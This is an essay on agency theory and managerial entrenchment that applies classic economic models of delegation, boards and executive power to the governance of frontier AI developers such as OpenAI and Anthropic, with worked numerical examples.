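# Managerial Entrenchment and Agency Theory Applied to Frontier AI Developers

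## Owners, boards, executives and staff: the background

Agency theory is the branch of economics that studies delegation, in which a principal gives work to an agent who has some freedom in how to do it and interests of their own. One problem that can result is managerial entrenchment, in which a manager becomes able to keep the job, and wide discretion in it, when the owners or overseers would be better off with someone else. Scholars first studied these problems in railways, utilities and oil companies. The same problems now arise at frontier AI developers, the businesses that build the most capable AI systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceX, which owns xAI.

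### The parties and the legal forms

Investors supply money in return for a claim on future profits, and usually some votes. The board of directors oversees the company and can appoint and dismiss the chief executive, who runs it from day to day. Research staff design, train and test the models. Cloud companies and chipmakers supply the computing power to train and run the models, and several have also bought shares in the developers. Some developers add a guardian body, which is a board, nonprofit or trust with legal power over the company to protect its stated mission. Anthropic, for instance, has a trust whose members hold no financial stake and can choose most of the directors.

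Directors have a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation to use their power with care and loyalty for someone else's benefit. They owe this duty to the company and its shareholders in an ordinary company, and to the charitable mission in a nonprofit, even if that mission is "seemingly amorphous", as the lawyers Michael Peregrine and Robert Louthian and the governance scholar Charles Elson write in *Corporate Governance Lessons from the OpenAI Controversy* (CLS Blue Sky Blog).

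A nonprofit parent is an organisation without shareholders that controls a business. OpenAI's is the OpenAI Foundation, which can appoint and remove every director of the commercial company, according to *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh shareholders' returns against the interests of the people the company affects and a stated public purpose. OpenAI's commercial company and Anthropic are both PBCs. Anthropic's stated purpose is the responsible development of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity".

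In a multi-class share structure, some shares carry more votes, or different votes, than others. Companies have used such structures for about a century. Means (1931), in *The Separation of Ownership and Control in American Industry*, described how the bank Dillon Read controlled the carmaker Dodge Brothers. Four-fifths of the common stock that Dodge issued in 1925 had no vote for directors, so Dillon Read needed just over half of the remainder, an investment of less than $2.25 million, to control a company worth $130 million.

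### Ownership without control

Adam Smith complained in 1776 that company directors, who managed other people's money, would never watch over it as partners watch over their own. The lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means supported this concern with statistics in *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932). Means did the statistical work. In an article the year before, he had distinguished ownership (having an interest in a business), management (acting for it) and control (having power over it). He identified who controlled a company by finding out who could actually choose a majority of its board.

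Managers with almost no shares can pass that test. When thousands of people each own a tiny fraction of a company, a small shareholder can ignore the yearly election, travel to the meeting and cast a vote that changes nothing, or sign a proxy, a form that hands the vote to a committee. The existing management picks the committee, which votes for management's candidates, so management becomes what Means called a "self-perpetuating body". At the end of 1929 the largest shareholder of the Pennsylvania Railroad held about a third of one per cent of the stock, and the twenty largest together held 2.7 per cent. The directors ran the railroad while owning at most 0.7 per cent between them.

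Means sorted the 200 largest American corporations outside finance by who controlled them. He classed 44 per cent of the companies, with 58 per cent of the wealth, as controlled by their own managers. Another 21 per cent were controlled through a legal device, such as non-voting stock or a chain of holding companies. He admitted that many of these classifications were careful guesses, and some later historians argue that big shareholders were always more common in America than Berle and Means implied. Cheffins and Bank (2009), in *Is Berle and Means Really a Myth?*, reviewed the challenges and concluded that ownership and control never separated completely in the United States, but that their separation is still the right place to start.

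The separation of ownership and control only partly describes AI companies. Ma and Shleifer (2025), in *The Invention of Corporate Governance*, note that the people who run major companies often own at most a percent or two, "unless they are founders or their heirs". Founders still run several AI developers. A founder with a large block of votes may have plenty of control and a fair amount of ownership, while outside investors and the people the mission is meant to serve have little control.

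### What delegation costs

The standard account of the price of delegation is by Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*. They define an agency relationship as a contract under which a principal engages an agent to perform a service and delegates some decisions to them. Lawyers use the word more narrowly. The American legal definition, which Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, quotes, requires that the agent be subject to the principal's control and makes the relation a fiduciary one. Economists ask only whether someone has delegated a decision, and then what the delegation costs. For Jensen and Meckling the agency cost has three parts:

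- monitoring, or what the principal spends on watching and limiting the agent;
- bonding, or what the agent spends on guarantees of good behaviour;
- the residual loss, or what the principal still loses because the agent's decisions differ from the ones that would have served the principal best.

A manager might want a $1 million refit of the head office that would add nothing to the company's value but that the manager would enjoy as much as $50,000 in cash. A manager who owned the whole company would bear the full $1 million and drop the idea. So would one who owned 95 per cent, the figure in Jensen and Meckling's own illustration, and would bear $950,000. A manager who owned 2 per cent would bear only $20,000 and go ahead, and the other shareholders would lose $980,000. If those shareholders spent $60,000 on an auditor, the manager spent $10,000 on publishing detailed accounts, and the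 refit shrank to $100,000 as a result, the outsiders would bear $98,000 of it. The agency cost would then be $60,000 plus $10,000 plus $98,000, or $168,000. This is much less than $980,000, but Jensen and Meckling think agency costs generally can't be reduced to zero.

Suppose a founder keeps a fraction α of a company and sells the rest. Each dollar of company money that the founder spends on personal comforts now costs the founder only α dollars, so spending rises and the company's value falls from V* to V′. Buyers who expect this will pay only (1 − α)V′ for their part. The founder's remaining stake is worth αV′, which brings the founder's total to V′, so the founder bears the whole fall in value, V* − V′. This gives founders a selfish reason to accept binding limits on their own conduct before they sell. The same reasoning suggests that if a company promises outsiders less than full devotion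 to profit, its share price should drop to match. Before Anthropic went public, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) predicted that the company's PBC status could lead some investors to discount the shares.

Perquisites are a convenient example but probably not the most serious problem. Jensen and Meckling thought that a manager's declining willingness to pursue difficult new ventures likely mattered more. Ma and Shleifer count four kinds of agency cost in the older literature: low effort, perquisites, growth for its own sake, and self-dealing. The remedy has to fit the kind of cost. A modest shareholding will deter a manager from taking a perquisite worth only a few cents to them for each dollar the firm spends, but not from diverting the whole dollar to themselves. This is why Berle and Means relied on the law, whereas Jensen and Meckling relied on markets.

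The most drastic market remedy is the takeover, in which a bidder buys the shares and replaces the managers. Ma and Shleifer report that 143 of the Fortune 500, or 28 per cent, lost their independence during the 1980s. The threat of takeover disappears where founders hold most of the votes or a guardian body picks most of the directors, because buying the ordinary shares no longer gives a bidder control of the board.

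### Entrenchment, exit, voice and loyalty

A caretaker would be entrenched in a block of flats if he alone knew where the pipes ran and he knew every plumber in town well. The owners could dismiss him at any annual meeting, and nothing in his contract would protect him. They would complain but keep him, because the first burst pipe without him would cost more than a year of his bad work. Legal arrangements can also entrench a manager, and Means again had an example. Shareholders of the Interborough Rapid Transit Company, which ran subway lines in New York, had placed their votes with a group of trustees for five years. The trustees could renew the agreement five times without asking anyone, so it could last thirty years.

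The economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) describes two ways people respond when they are unhappy with how an organisation is going. They can leave (exit) or try to change things from within (voice). Loyalty makes members slower to leave. When a local school gets worse, some parents move their children and others complain at meetings, while a parent who went there as a child may put up with a lot before leaving. Exit and voice affect each other. A head teacher listens more to parents who could easily go elsewhere, but if the parents who care most about standards leave first, fewer people complain and the school may keep getting worse.

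### The right to dismiss and the power to do it

Jensen and Meckling's model assumes that outside shareholders have no votes. In a footnote, they leave the value of "the right to hire and fire the manager" to a future paper. The legal right is clear enough, since the board is responsible for the company and the chief executive is its delegate, according to the CLS Blue Sky Blog. Yet when the board of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, he had the job back within days. Stokel-Walker distinguishes having a legal right to intervene from actually intervening. Economists call the legal right to make a decision formal authority, and effective control over the decision, whoever holds the right, real authority.

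The gap between formal authority and actual control is not peculiar to AI. In 1929 John D. Rockefeller Jr., who held 14.5 per cent of Standard Oil of Indiana and had in effect controlled it for years, asked its chairman, Colonel Robert Stewart, to resign. Stewart refused. He denied Rockefeller the use of the company's proxy machinery, kept the full support of the board and sought the backing of the 16,000 employees who owned stock. Rockefeller hired eminent lawyers, wrote to the shareholders at great expense and won with 59 per cent of all outstanding votes. Means, who recounts the dispute, doubted that someone with less money and prestige could have won with the same shareholding. Formal authority can therefore prevail, but Rockefeller had unusual resources and was fighting for an asset that would survive the dispute.

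### Why an AI developer is an unusual case

Much of an AI company's value depends on the knowledge and cooperation of a small number of researchers, who can leave. Economists call such skill human capital, and the company cannot own it because it stays with the person. Jensen and Meckling describe a smaller version of this problem, in which a manager needs the cooperation of subordinates but can't control them perfectly, so they take some of the company's resources for their own ends. The problem is worse when staff are hard to replace. An oil company in 1929 could replace most of its workers, while a frontier developer that loses its leading research staff may have nobody to hire in their place.

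The second peculiarity is the need for capital. Training frontier models takes more computing power than any charity could pay for out of donations. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog, OpenAI's for-profit subsidiaries existed to attract enough outside money for computing power and talent while the nonprofit's board stayed in charge. In the ordinary theory, having to return to investors repeatedly is a healthy discipline on managers. At a company with a guardian body, it also disciplines the guardian, because a board that makes a decision investors dislike may find the next round of funding harder to raise, even if the decision serves the mission well.

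The mission's beneficiary is "humanity", which cannot vote, sell shares or attend meetings. Agency problems can arise without shareholders, and Jensen and Meckling stressed that they also exist in nonprofits and public bodies. The chain of agents is longer in the AI case. A guardian body acts for humanity, directors act for the guardian body, a chief executive acts for the directors, and researchers act for the chief executive. Each link has its own monitoring costs and residual loss. Jensen and Meckling could express that loss in dollars because shareholders want money. Nobody has a comparable figure for humanity's loss when a company releases a model too early or too late.

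Legal scholars disagree about whether such a structure puts investors or the mission at greater risk. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, worry about investors. OpenAI and Anthropic raise billions from people who want profit, then let self-appointed individuals decide how much of that profit to give up for humanity's sake, a tension Fried and Reiter call potentially unmanageable. The Harvard Law Review's chapter *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues instead that both companies will drift towards profit anyway, because limits on shareholders do not restrain "superstakeholders", people to whom the company has given large stakes in its future profits. If the chapter is right, the guardians could keep their legal powers while the people with the most to gain from growth steer the company.

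## Why a board that guards a mission is a weak overseer

Guardians can lose control of a company even if they are neither lazy nor corrupt. Revenue and model releases are easy to count, but nobody can measure how well a company serves humanity. Guardians gain almost nothing personally from watching closely, and executives know far more than the guardians about what the company is building. Long before AI companies existed, economists studied all of these problems using schoolteachers, hospitals and industrial conglomerates as examples.

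### Rewarding what can be measured

Around 1990 Americans were arguing about whether to pay teachers based on their pupils' test scores. Critics said teachers would neglect what the tests didn't measure, such as curiosity, creative thinking and good writing. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, worked out when the critics are right. In their model, the agent divides effort among several tasks, and the principal can observe results for only some of them.

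Suppose there are two tasks and the principal can measure only task 1. The principal pays a fixed wage plus a bonus of p for each unit of measured result. The best bonus is

p = (B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂) ÷ (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ and B₂ are what a little more effort on each task is worth to the principal. The C terms describe the agent's cost of effort. The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ is the effort that the agent withdraws from task 2 for each extra unit put into task 1. The numerator is therefore the value of more measured work minus the value of the unmeasured work it displaces. The denominator shrinks the bonus further if the measure is noisy (a large σ²) and the agent dislikes risk (a large r). It equals 1 if the measure is exact.

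The best bonus for releases falls quickly when release work displaces safety testing. In an invented example, an hour spent on getting a model released is worth 10 to the mission, an hour of safety testing is worth 16, and each extra hour on the release takes half an hour from testing. With an exact measure, the best bonus is 10 − 8 = 2, compared with 10 if releases were the only task. If safety testing is worth 25 an hour, the best bonus is −2.5, so the principal should charge the agent for each release, even though releases are valuable in themselves.

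If the same work makes a model both safer and easier to sell, C₁₂ is negative, and rewarding sales also increases safety effort. Some safety work is probably like this, since customers don't want a model that ignores their instructions. This is less likely to be true of a test that would delay a launch by two months to check for a rare catastrophe.

Holmstrom and Milgrom consider a homeowner who hires a builder. Some of the builder's work is easy to measure, such as finishing on time, and some isn't, such as attention to detail. If the job is worthless without the unmeasured part, the best contract is a fixed fee with no bonus, even if the builder doesn't mind risk. The builder will work a certain number of hours without a bonus and doesn't care how they are divided, so he will divide them as the homeowner asks. Any bonus for speed, however small, moves all of his hours to speed. The result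 depends on the builder being willing to do some work for its own sake, which seems true of many AI researchers.

Frontier developers pay their people in the opposite way, with large stakes in the company. Fried and Reiter cite a February 2026 estimate that each of Anthropic's seven founders held a little under 2 per cent of the company, worth about $7 billion. On those figures, a $10 billion increase in the company's value makes each founder about $180 million richer, while quietly averting a danger might not affect the value at all. Pay can't be the whole explanation, though. Fried and Reiter also note that in 2023 OpenAI did not allow Altman to hold a financial interest in its commercial arm, because he counted as an independent director of the nonprofit. Shares in OpenAI therefore can't explain why he was drawn towards faster commercial growth.

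Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest that the principal give the easily measured tasks to one person and the rest to another, and offer the first person stronger incentives. An AI developer could do this by keeping its safety testers on fixed salaries, away from the product teams. But someone still has to weigh the testers' findings against the launch date, and if that is an executive with a large shareholding, the problem remains at the executive level.

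The guardians' own work is just as hard to measure. Fried and Reiter argue that a company can't design incentives that would make guardians pursue a goal as open-ended as benefiting society. Neither Delaware's PBC statute nor any court has specified how directors should balance profit, the people affected and the public benefit. In Fried and Reiter's example, directors could weight the three equally, or give profit 20 per cent and the others 40 per cent each. A court will accept nearly any choice by directors who were informed and had no conflict of interest, so it is hard to prove that a guardian has failed, whether by doing too little or too much.

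### Nobody owns the benefit

A residual claimant receives whatever is left after a business has paid everyone else. In an ordinary company, this is the shareholder. An investor who owns 5 per cent of a $100 billion company saves $50 million if their oversight prevents a 1 per cent loss, while a trustee with no stake saves none of their own money by doing the same work.

Nonprofits have no residual claimants, and legal scholar Henry Hansmann's *The Role of Nonprofit Enterprise* (1980) explains why that can be useful. Someone who donates to famine relief abroad can't see whether the food arrives. The owners of a for-profit relief company could deliver less and keep the difference, but a nonprofit's managers have less reason to cheat because they may not distribute profits to themselves. This is a good argument for letting a nonprofit control a technology whose benefits the public can't inspect.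 But the same rule removes the reward for monitoring the managers, and many nonprofits, including OpenAI's, have boards that choose their own successors.

No one can take over a nonprofit by buying its shares, because it has none. In *Separation of Ownership and Control* (1983), the economists Eugene Fama and Michael Jensen argued that big donors watch over it instead by sitting on the board, where they protect their own gifts. This may have described OpenAI in its early years, when it ran on donations. Then Elon Musk, one of its founders and donors, left the board in 2018, and in 2019 the nonprofit put its business into a commercial subsidiary so that Microsoft could invest $1 billion. From then on, most of the money came from investors, who wanted a return. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) never had donors.

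Edward Glaeser argued in *The Governance of Not-for-Profit Firms* (2002) that when neither owners nor donors are watching an organisation, its most skilled employees often shape it. Hospitals come to suit their doctors and universities come to suit their professors, within limits set by the need to attract customers and gifts. At an AI developer, the equivalent employees would be the leading researchers. Unlike professors, they own shares, so an organisation run to suit them would probably also put a lot of weight on growth.

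The way guardians are appointed doesn't correct any of this. Anthropic chose the first members of its trust. The serving trustees now choose their successors for one-year terms, in consultation with the company's directors and chief executive. The trust has room for five voting trustees, but Fried and Reiter counted only three in January 2026. Short terms normally discipline office-holders, but here fellow trustees decide on reappointment, and they gain no more from strictness than the person they are judging.

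The OpenAI Foundation is a partial exception. It owns 26 per cent of the commercial company and can spend the proceeds on causes its directors favour, so it has a reason to watch the company. But the reward is money, which encourages it to watch profits rather than the mission. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, said of directors who sit on both boards that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

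Self-appointing guardians can oversee a company fairly well when their goal is financial. A charitable trust holds about 80 per cent of the votes in The Hershey Company, the chocolate maker, and its trustees choose their own successors. Their duty is to keep money flowing to a school, so a fall in profits is also a visible failure of the mission. Fried and Reiter report that the Danish drug company Novo Nordisk, which a foundation controls, pursues profit much as its competitors do. Some agency costs remain even at Hershey, but these companies suggest that choosing one's own successors isn't enough to ruin oversight, and that oversight is weaker when the guardians also have no visible result to answer for.

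### The executive knows more

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) models a principal who has the legal right to decide and an agent who may know more. One of the paper's examples is a board and its chief executive, so I'll call the principal the overseer.

The overseer and the agent can carry out one project or none. Several candidate projects look identical until someone studies them, and some are bad enough that choosing blindly is worse than doing nothing. The overseer puts in effort and learns the truth with probability E. The agent does the same and succeeds with probability e. What happens next depends on who has learned what:

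- If the overseer is informed, she picks her favourite project. It is worth B to her and, on average, βb to the agent.
- If only the agent is informed, he proposes his own favourite. It is worth b to him and, on average, αB to her. She approves it, because αB is better than nothing.
- If neither is informed, nothing goes ahead.

The numbers α and β lie between 0 and 1 and measure how far the two sides' interests agree. The payoffs are then

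overseer: E·B + (1 − E)·e·αB − cost of her effort

agent: E·βb + (1 − E)·e·b − cost of his effort

The overseer investigates until her marginal cost reaches (1 − αe)B, so she investigates less when the agent is well informed or when she trusts his choices. The agent investigates until his marginal cost reaches (1 − E)b, so he works harder when she is less likely to overrule him.

Suppose that B = 100, b = 10 and α = 0.5, and that the agent's effort costs 5e². The overseer's effort costs 75E² at first, then 150E² after the technology becomes harder to understand.

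| | Overseer's cost 75E² | Overseer's cost 150E² |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer's chance of learning the truth (E) | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Agent's chance of learning the truth (e) | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Overseer makes the choice | 50% | 20% |
| Overseer approves the agent's choice | 25% | 64% |
| Nothing goes ahead | 25% | 16% |
| Overseer's payoff after effort costs | 43.75 | 46 |

In both columns the overseer has the same legal right to reject every proposal the agent makes. But real authority has passed to the agent, who gets his way in 64 per cent of cases instead of 25. Effort shifts in exactly the same way if her costs stay at 75E² and her personal stake B falls from 100 to 50. A guardian with little to gain from the mission will therefore behave like one who finds the technology baffling, and many guardians probably fit both descriptions.

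The overseer ends up slightly better off in the bottom row, which may be surprising. She saves effort, and the agent finds more good projects when he expects her to leave him alone. Aghion and Tirole treat this as the main benefit of losing control. Whether it outweighs the loss depends heavily on α. If α is only 0.1, doubling the overseer's costs cuts her payoff from about 34.6 to about 21.3. Ignorance does little harm to an overseer whose executive mostly wants what she wants, but a company sets up a guardian body in case that stops being true.

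Information that the agent already has may not reach her either. He can make her investigation easier by sharing it, but he wants to only if β is greater than e, because he gets βb when she becomes informed and eb on average when she doesn't. With β = 0.6, he would help her in the first column, where e is 0.5, but not in the second, where it is 0.8. So the overseer who most needs help is the least likely to get it. Lying, which the model doesn't include, can make matters worse. Former OpenAI directors testified in 2026 that Altman had misled them, according to Fortune (2026).

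Time pressure has a similar effect. Suppose the overseer has a chance h of learning the truth in each month of investigation, and a better product will replace this one after T months. While she waits, she loses the income from the agent's proposal. If we ignore interest, Aghion and Tirole's condition implies that she should approve immediately whenever α/(1 − α) is at least h × T. With α = 0.5, the left side is 1. If h is 10 per cent and the product will last six months, h × T is 0.6 and she approves immediately. If it will last 20 months, h × T is 2 and she should investigate for up to ten months. New AI models go out of date quickly, so their overseers are closer to the first case. A guardian who cared only about safety would lose nothing by waiting, so the pressure affects guardians who believe that delay also harms the mission, for instance by letting a less careful rival get ahead.

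Adding overseers doesn't necessarily help. If several principals share the benefit of investigating, each is tempted to leave the work to the others. In Aghion and Tirole's model, this usually weakens oversight, unless investigating becomes harder so quickly that dividing the work saves a great deal of effort.

The basic version doesn't fit the release of a dangerous model in one important way. In that version, an uninformed overseer approves proposals because they benefit her on average, but approving blindly could be a terrible idea if a proposal might be disastrous. Aghion and Tirole discuss a variant in which one of the candidate projects would harm the principal. Even an uninformed principal can then use her formal authority by refusing everything until the agent provides evidence that rules out the harmful project. This works only with what they call hard information, which the other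 side can check for itself. Test results that an outsider can reproduce would qualify, but an executive's assurance would not.

### Who decides on a model release

According to Stokel-Walker, OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards, and then the chief executive or someone he designates decides whether the model is safe enough to release. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee has the legal power to halt a release. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which sets out this process, also lets the committee review decisions and ask leadership for reports and information.

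In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the advisory group supplies the agent's knowledge, while the committee has to gather its own. The committee can ask for almost anything, but it has to know what to ask for, and the people who prepare the answers report to the executive whose decision it is checking. OpenAI has slightly narrowed this information gap. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the Foundation's board in September 2026, is a non-voting observer on the commercial board. Most other Foundation directors sit on both boards, so they should see more of the business but be less independent of it.

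Anthropic's published policy has changed more. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary from an AI governance research organisation, the first version committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of danger. Under the second version, from October 2024, staff compiled a report on what a new model could do. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, then decided whether the model was far enough below the danger threshold. If they chose to go ahead, they had to share the decision and the report with the board and the trustees before the release, so the overseers saw the evidence only after the decision, in a report the company had written.

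The third version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026. It introduces Risk Reports and sets rules for external reviewers, including how Anthropic selects them and what access they get. External review is the closest thing in either company's policy to hard information, but its value to the trustees depends on whether the reviewers are independent and start early enough to affect a release. The third version also weakened the commitment to pause. Fried and Reiter cite a newspaper report that Anthropic would no longer hold back a dangerous model if a competitor had released a comparable or better one.

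At Anthropic, it is harder to tell who makes the final decision on releasing a powerful but possibly dangerous model. Stokel-Walker found that the prospectus for its stock market listing in November 2026 doesn't make this clear, and Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told him that he hadn't seen any explicit requirement to defer to the board. The trustees can replace the directors they elect, but Fried and Reiter found that, unlike OpenAI's Foundation, they have no veto over safety decisions. Trustees who objected to a release would have to persuade the directors, or replace them and hope that the new ones acted in time.

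### When the guardians are the ones who err

The discussion so far has assumed that the overseer should have more control. Zohar Goshen and Richard Squire challenge that assumption in *Principal Costs* (2017), pointing out that principals who hold control can make honest mistakes or act selfishly, just as agents can. Giving investors more power reduces the cost of bad managers but increases the cost of bad investors. The best arrangement minimizes the total of these costs, and it differs from company to company. Goshen and Squire wrote about investors, but their argument applies even more strongly to guardians, who don't lose their own money when they make mistakes.

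Fried and Reiter offer the most developed version of this objection for AI companies. They think guardians may do too much as well as too little, which is the failure most critics expect, and that guardians can harm investors and their own mission at the same time. Fried and Reiter call this "double trouble". By their count, only three companies have ever combined profit-seeking investors with self-appointed guardians whose mission conflicts sharply with profit: OpenAI, Anthropic and the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's.

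When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to an eleven-member board on which nine directors chose their own successors and had primary responsibility for the company's social mission and the integrity of its brand. Unilever appointed the chief executive and kept control of finance and operations. The two sides kept their quarrels private for about twenty years. The directors wanted to end sales in the Israeli-occupied territories, and in July 2021, at the board's insistence and over Unilever's objections, Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew the licence of the Israeli business that made and sold its ice cream. At least six American states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities, and Unilever's market value quickly fell by almost $10 billion.

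In June 2022 Unilever transferred the Israeli business to the licensee, who can now sell Ben & Jerry's in Israel and the territories indefinitely. The directors had brought about the opposite of what they wanted. In 2025 Unilever spun off its ice cream brands into a new company. That company imposed a term limit that removed the chair and two other directors, and the remaining independent directors resigned. Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI. The board's dismissal of Altman put the investors' money at risk, and it ended with Altman back in charge and some of the most safety-minded researchers leaving.

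The comparison is useful, but it is limited evidence on its own. Fried and Reiter acknowledge that it rests on two companies, and they say they don't know whether guardians at OpenAI are good or bad for society overall. Fried also discloses that he was an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes. Some of the evidence of harm is ambiguous. Unilever published disappointing results around the time of the boycott announcement, so the directors can't be responsible for all of the $10 billion. At OpenAI, an independent review found that a breakdown in trust, not concern about safety, led to Altman's dismissal. Fried and Reiter reply that the damage was the same whatever the motive. That is true for the investors, but the review's finding weakens the claim that devotion to the mission caused the damage.

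Both cases can also be read as the result of a dangerous mixture of strong legal rights and weak control, more than of too much power. The Ben & Jerry's directors could make an announcement, but Unilever appointed the chief executive and could sell the Israeli business without them. OpenAI's directors could dismiss Altman, but they couldn't make the staff or Microsoft accept it. Both boards used their formal authority against people who had more real authority, and lost. The mission suffered because others could undo what the boards had done. The quieter years at Ben & Jerry's fit this reading. According to the board, Unilever dropped a plan to close a Vermont factory in 2008 after the directors objected, without anyone outside needing to take sides.

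Fried and Reiter's preferred protection is a "kill switch". By their account in spring 2026, a sufficiently large majority of Anthropic's shareholders could amend the trust without the trustees' consent, and so presumably dismiss the trustees, though the company hadn't disclosed how large the majority must be. They expect this threat to discourage unreasonable decisions by the trust's appointees, but accept that it also makes guardians more likely to do too little. Goshen and Squire describe the same trade-off, in which reducing one kind of cost raises another. With the stock market listing, Anthropic's founders now hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters. If those votes count towards the majority, outside investors can't use the kill switch without the founders.

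Fried and Reiter doubt that OpenAI's present guardians will repeat the events of 2023 any time soon, though they think the risk will grow as people and circumstances change. The new directors presumably got their seats partly because others expected them to behave differently. Rivals have caught up, so holding back one company would do less good. And engineers whose project the guardians stopped could take it to another company or start their own. Even guardians who knew everything the executives know would have to consider who might leave if they said no.

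## How an executive becomes too costly to replace

Some of the cost of replacing a chief executive is unavoidable, since a good one is hard to match. But executives can also use company money to raise that cost over the years. *Management Entrenchment* (Shleifer and Vishny, 1989) explains how, with examples that include more junior employees. A secretary can devise a filing system that nobody else can follow, and a plant manager can make sure he is always halfway through a project that only he can finish. Dismissing either would then be expensive, even though neither has broken any rule.

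### Investing in one's own importance

Shleifer and Vishny describe a railway with spare cash that its owners would do best to take as dividends. The chief executive is the best available person to run a railway, so he spends the cash on upgrading the line instead. The owners now have more money in a business that he runs better than anyone else could, so he can ask for more in return.

In their model, the company's value under the present executive, before his pay, is

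a × B(I) − p × I

Here I is the amount of investment, p is the price of each unit, a is the executive's ability, and B(I) is the profit that the investment earns per unit of ability. Under a successor with a lower ability, a′, in this line of business, the company would be worth

a′ × B(I) − p × I

The cost is the same in both cases, because the money is already spent and nobody can resell the assets. The gap between the two values is therefore (a − a′) × B(I). It grows with every dollar invested, including dollars that return less than a dollar.

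Suppose a software company can build a product line that suits its chief executive's talents. An investment of $I million would earn a profit of $20√I million under him and 80 per cent of that under the best successor. He owns 10 per cent of the shares. Once the company has spent the money, he can bargain for a quarter of the difference between the two profits in extra pay, perks and pet projects. The company has other businesses, so any loss on the product line reduces their value.

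| $ million | Invest 100 | Invest 225 | Invest 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit under the incumbent | 200 | 300 | 400 |
| Profit under the successor | 160 | 240 | 320 |
| Gap | 40 | 60 | 80 |
| Value under the incumbent, after the investment | 100 | 75 | 0 |
| Incumbent's extra pay and perks | 10 | 15 | 20 |
| Incumbent's 10 per cent of what is left | 9 | 6 | −2 |
| Incumbent's total | 19 | 21 | 18 |

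The other shareholders want to invest $100 million. The executive prefers $225 million, because the larger investment raises his pay by $5 million while his shares lose only $3 million. It reduces the company's value by $25 million. Shleifer and Vishny stress that an executive's pay may be tiny next to the value of the company, while the bad investments he makes to raise his pay can be enormous.

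The $60 million gap also gives him room for manoeuvre. He takes $15 million of it as pay and perks, so his decisions could become $45 million worse before the owners gained anything by dismissing him.

The shareholders would have done slightly better with the less able successor from the start. He would have taken no extra pay, invested $64 million, the sum that suited his ability, and earned $128 million, leaving the shareholders with $64 million. Under the incumbent they have $60 million. But once the $225 million has been spent, keeping the incumbent is the right decision, because he will produce $285 million after his extra pay and the successor would produce only $240 million.

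More generally, an executive who owns a fraction s of the shares and captures a fraction k of any increase in the gap will keep investing until

s(aB′ − p) + (1 − s)k(a − a′)B′ = 0

where B′ is the extra profit, per unit of ability, from one more unit of investment. At the level that is best for the owners, aB′ equals p, so the part of the equation that concerns his shares is zero. The part that concerns his pay is still positive, so he carries on, in this example to about $210 million. A large shareholding restrains him. With half the shares he would choose $100 million from the table, and with 2 per cent he would choose $400 million. Shleifer and Vishny expect the board or a hostile bidder to step in at some point before things get that bad.

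Economists had usually worried about underinvestment. Someone who puts their own money into a relationship invests too little because they fear hold-up, in which the other side extracts better terms once the money is committed. An executive, by contrast, invests too much because he is spending the shareholders' money and can hold them up afterwards.

Some spending does not protect an executive, because a successor can dismiss extra staff and a company can get its money back on assets that are easy to resell. An executive whose skills no longer suit the company may buy a business that needs those skills. Shleifer and Vishny give the example of a marketing specialist whose company has lost its technological lead and now needs a cost-cutter. If he acquires a firm with established brands, the board has a reason to keep him.

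Executives also influence how the company makes promises. A written contract binds the company no matter who runs it, but an understanding based on one person's word may end when that person leaves. Shleifer and Vishny mention that the film-maker Steven Spielberg threatened to stop making films with Warner if its chief executive, his friend Steve Ross, left. Ross was among the highest-paid chief executives in the United States.

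### A friendlier board

A successful executive can also affect who oversees him. *Endogenously Chosen Boards of Directors and Their Monitoring of the CEO* (Hermalin and Weisbach, 1998) models the sitting directors and the chief executive as bargaining over who fills each board vacancy. The chief executive's bargaining power depends on how good the directors think he is compared with likely successors.

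A new chief executive is unproven, so the directors watch him closely. After some good years they think a replacement would probably be worse, so he can ask for a director who will question him less. They agree, because they would rather have slightly weaker oversight than lose him. The next time he asks, there are fewer directors to object. Every step may be reasonable, but the company ends up with a weak board that his successor inherits.

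Graham, Kim and Leary (2019), in *CEO-Board Dynamics*, tested this on more than 87,000 company-years of American data from 1918 to 2011, covering over 16,000 chief executives. They compared each company with itself over time, which most earlier studies could not do. As the theory predicts, the share of independent directors fell as a chief executive's tenure lengthened, and fell faster after good results. But the decline was only 0.14 percentage points a year. At that rate, a typical ten-member board would take about 70 years to replace one independent director with an insider.

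After 2002, when stock exchanges began to require a majority of independent directors, even this small effect disappeared. Long-serving chief executives became more likely to chair the board instead. Graham (2017) reported in *CEO Power and Board Dynamics*, an earlier summary of the same research, that powerful chief executives were less likely than others to lose their jobs when results were poor.

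Boards seem to become more lenient with a chief executive over the executive's tenure, but measures of formal independence seem to capture little of this change. Graham and his colleagues counted directors as independent if they had never been officers of the company and didn't share the chief executive's surname. A director could pass that test and still owe the seat to the chief executive.

At two AI developers, an executive chairs the board without having had to bargain for the position. Musk is chairman, chief executive and chief technical officer of SpaceX, according to the company's *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus for its stock market listing. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) lists the company's president, Daniela Amodei, as chairperson. She is the sister of the chief executive, Dario Amodei, but the trust elects most of the directors, so having an insider in the chair matters less there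 than at SpaceX.

### The price boards put on a dismissal

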